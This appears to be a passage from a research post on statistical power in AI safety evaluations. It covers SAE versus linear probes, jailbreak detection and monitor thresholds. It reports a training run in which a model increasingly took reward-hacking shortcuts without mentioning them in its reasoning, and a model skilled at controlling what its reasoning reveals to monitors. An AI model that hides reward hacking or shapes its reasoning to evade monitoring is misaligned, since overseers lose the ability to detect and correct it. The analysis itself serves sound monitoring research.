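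To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11.2% to 36.4%, a study would need about 41 independent shortcuts from the start of training and 41 from the end. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one would take a sample more than 100 times as large.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent ones rising from 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. That fall of about 10% is hard to reconcile with the 61% drop in hacking words. Perhaps the model still mentioned many of its shortcuts but described them more mildly. If so, a classifier that looked for blunt admissions might overstate how much silent shortcuts rose by counting some of these among them.

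Classifier error could explain the whole rise, though, only if the classifier mislabeled about a quarter of the shortcuts at the end of training but not at the start. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

Google analysed one small training run and one comparison run, so its figures can't show how much results vary between training seeds. By the 2.77σ_g rule, a 25-point difference between two runs would be within normal variation only if the standard deviation between runs was at least 9 points, which seems unlikely but possible. Google uses the result to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, and it hardly matters for that decision whether the true rise was 15 points or 30.

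### Do SAE probes beat simple probes?

To detect a known concept inside a model, researchers can train a probe on SAE features or directly on the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares the two approaches on 113 datasets. It measures performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

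In one study, researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit of five standard methods would help. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUC and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes in the toolkit and once without. When data was plentiful and balanced, SAE probes were picked on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also had no average advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

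The comparison should have been precise enough to detect a general advantage of 0.01 in AUC. The average test set had 1,945 examples, which gives an AUC near 0.9 a standard error of about 0.007, so a gap of 0.01 on one dataset could easily be chance. Averaging over 113 datasets reduces the error in the difference to somewhere around 0.001 or 0.002. However, the toolkit design hides gains on a few datasets. The difference is exactly zero where the selected method doesn't change, so a gain of 0.01 on 14 datasets would raise the average by only about 0.001.

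The choice of baseline mattered more than random error. SAE probes beat standard probes 2.2% of the time when they used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time when they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues built a standard probe that also used the whole prompt, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions a sample of 60. On those counts, the drop from nine wins to four could be chance, but four wins out of 46 has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 20%, far below half.

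The team's companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a stronger baseline.

Differences among SAE designs were too small for the same tests to resolve. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

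At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could recognise harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. Linear probes on the activations had an AUC of about 0.999. A probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the SAE was fine-tuned on chat data. The test set had 3,850 prompts. If half were harmful, the standard error of an AUC around 0.95 is about 0.004, so both losses are roughly ten standard errors or more. The difference between the two SAEs is only about two standard errors, before counting training-seed noise. Smith and colleagues suggest that their setup may be too noisy to separate the SAE variants they tried.

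However, the unfamiliar prompts used only two new jailbreaks, so the sample size for a claim about new jailbreaks in general is closer to two than to 3,850.

In 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone wouldn't have justified this, but several other groups had found negative results on different tasks. The team also found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in its dataset, and fixing those flaws probably helped the linear probes.

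Later evidence has complicated the earlier findings but not overturned them. Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs come close to trained ones on several metrics, though their automated explanation scores came from single runs and have no error bars. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. That would fit both sets of results, since probing tests start from an already labelled concept.

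### Detectors that must rarely raise false alarms

AUC is a poor guide to which detector to deploy, because it averages over every possible alarm threshold. A company that screens millions of requests can tolerate very few false alarms, so it will use only the strictest thresholds.

In a hypothetical comparison, detector A gives harmful requests higher scores on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Detector B identifies 95% of harmful requests with certainty and gives the other 5% scores indistinguishable from those of harmless requests.

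| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| Harmful requests caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | 98% | 95.5% |
| At 1% | 83% | 95% |
| At 0.1% | 58% | 95% |
| At 0.01% | 33% | 95% |

Detector A has the higher AUC, but detector B catches many more harmful requests at the false-alarm rates a company could accept. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms. At that rate, A catches 58 of the harmful requests and B catches 95.

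AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful requests caught against the false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates from 0 to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUC. A detector with an AUC of 0.999 could therefore catch no harmful requests in that range. The linear probes' near-perfect AUC is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that they would work as a monitor.

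Measuring performance at a strict threshold takes many more harmless requests than harmful ones. About 17 harmful requests would be enough to distinguish catch rates of 95% and 58% with 80% power. But if half of Smith and colleagues' 3,850 prompts were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about two false alarms, far too few to set the threshold accurately. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes 100 false alarms, which requires 100,000 harmless requests.

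### Finer metrics or larger effects?

Smith and colleagues want SAE researchers to spend much less effort on small improvements in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding SAEs' fundamental limitations, especially those that hurt performance on practical tasks. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple baselines. On this view, a method isn't yet very useful for safety if it takes a hundred runs to detect its benefit.

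Showing that a system meets a safety limit takes fewer trials when its true failure rate is further below the limit. Suppose a rule allows a failure rate of 1%, and a developer wants an 80% chance of proving compliance with 95% confidence. This takes about 59,000 independent trials if the system's true rate is 0.9%, about 2,000 if it is 0.5%, and about 470 if it is 0.1%. Making the system safer can therefore be a better use of money than measuring it more precisely.

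The case for finer metrics is that small gains in SAE design can compound. Researchers who can't tell which changes help may never accumulate enough improvements to beat a baseline. Smith and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones. They also praise Matryoshka SAEs as a fairly incremental change that seems to have brought substantial progress on known flaws. But that example supports both sides, because the change was small but had a large effect on a metric aimed at a specific flaw.

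Finer metrics are probably worth the effort for people who develop interpretability methods, if the metrics also track something useful. Someone deciding whether to rely on a method for monitoring needs a large advantage on the actual task, because a gain that disappears when the judge, the baseline or the jailbreak changes wouldn't be much protection.

Sometimes nobody has measured the property at all. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what its written reasoning shows, which matters to anyone who monitors that reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that revealed it didn't exist yet. A crude test would probably have been enough to detect a difference that large.
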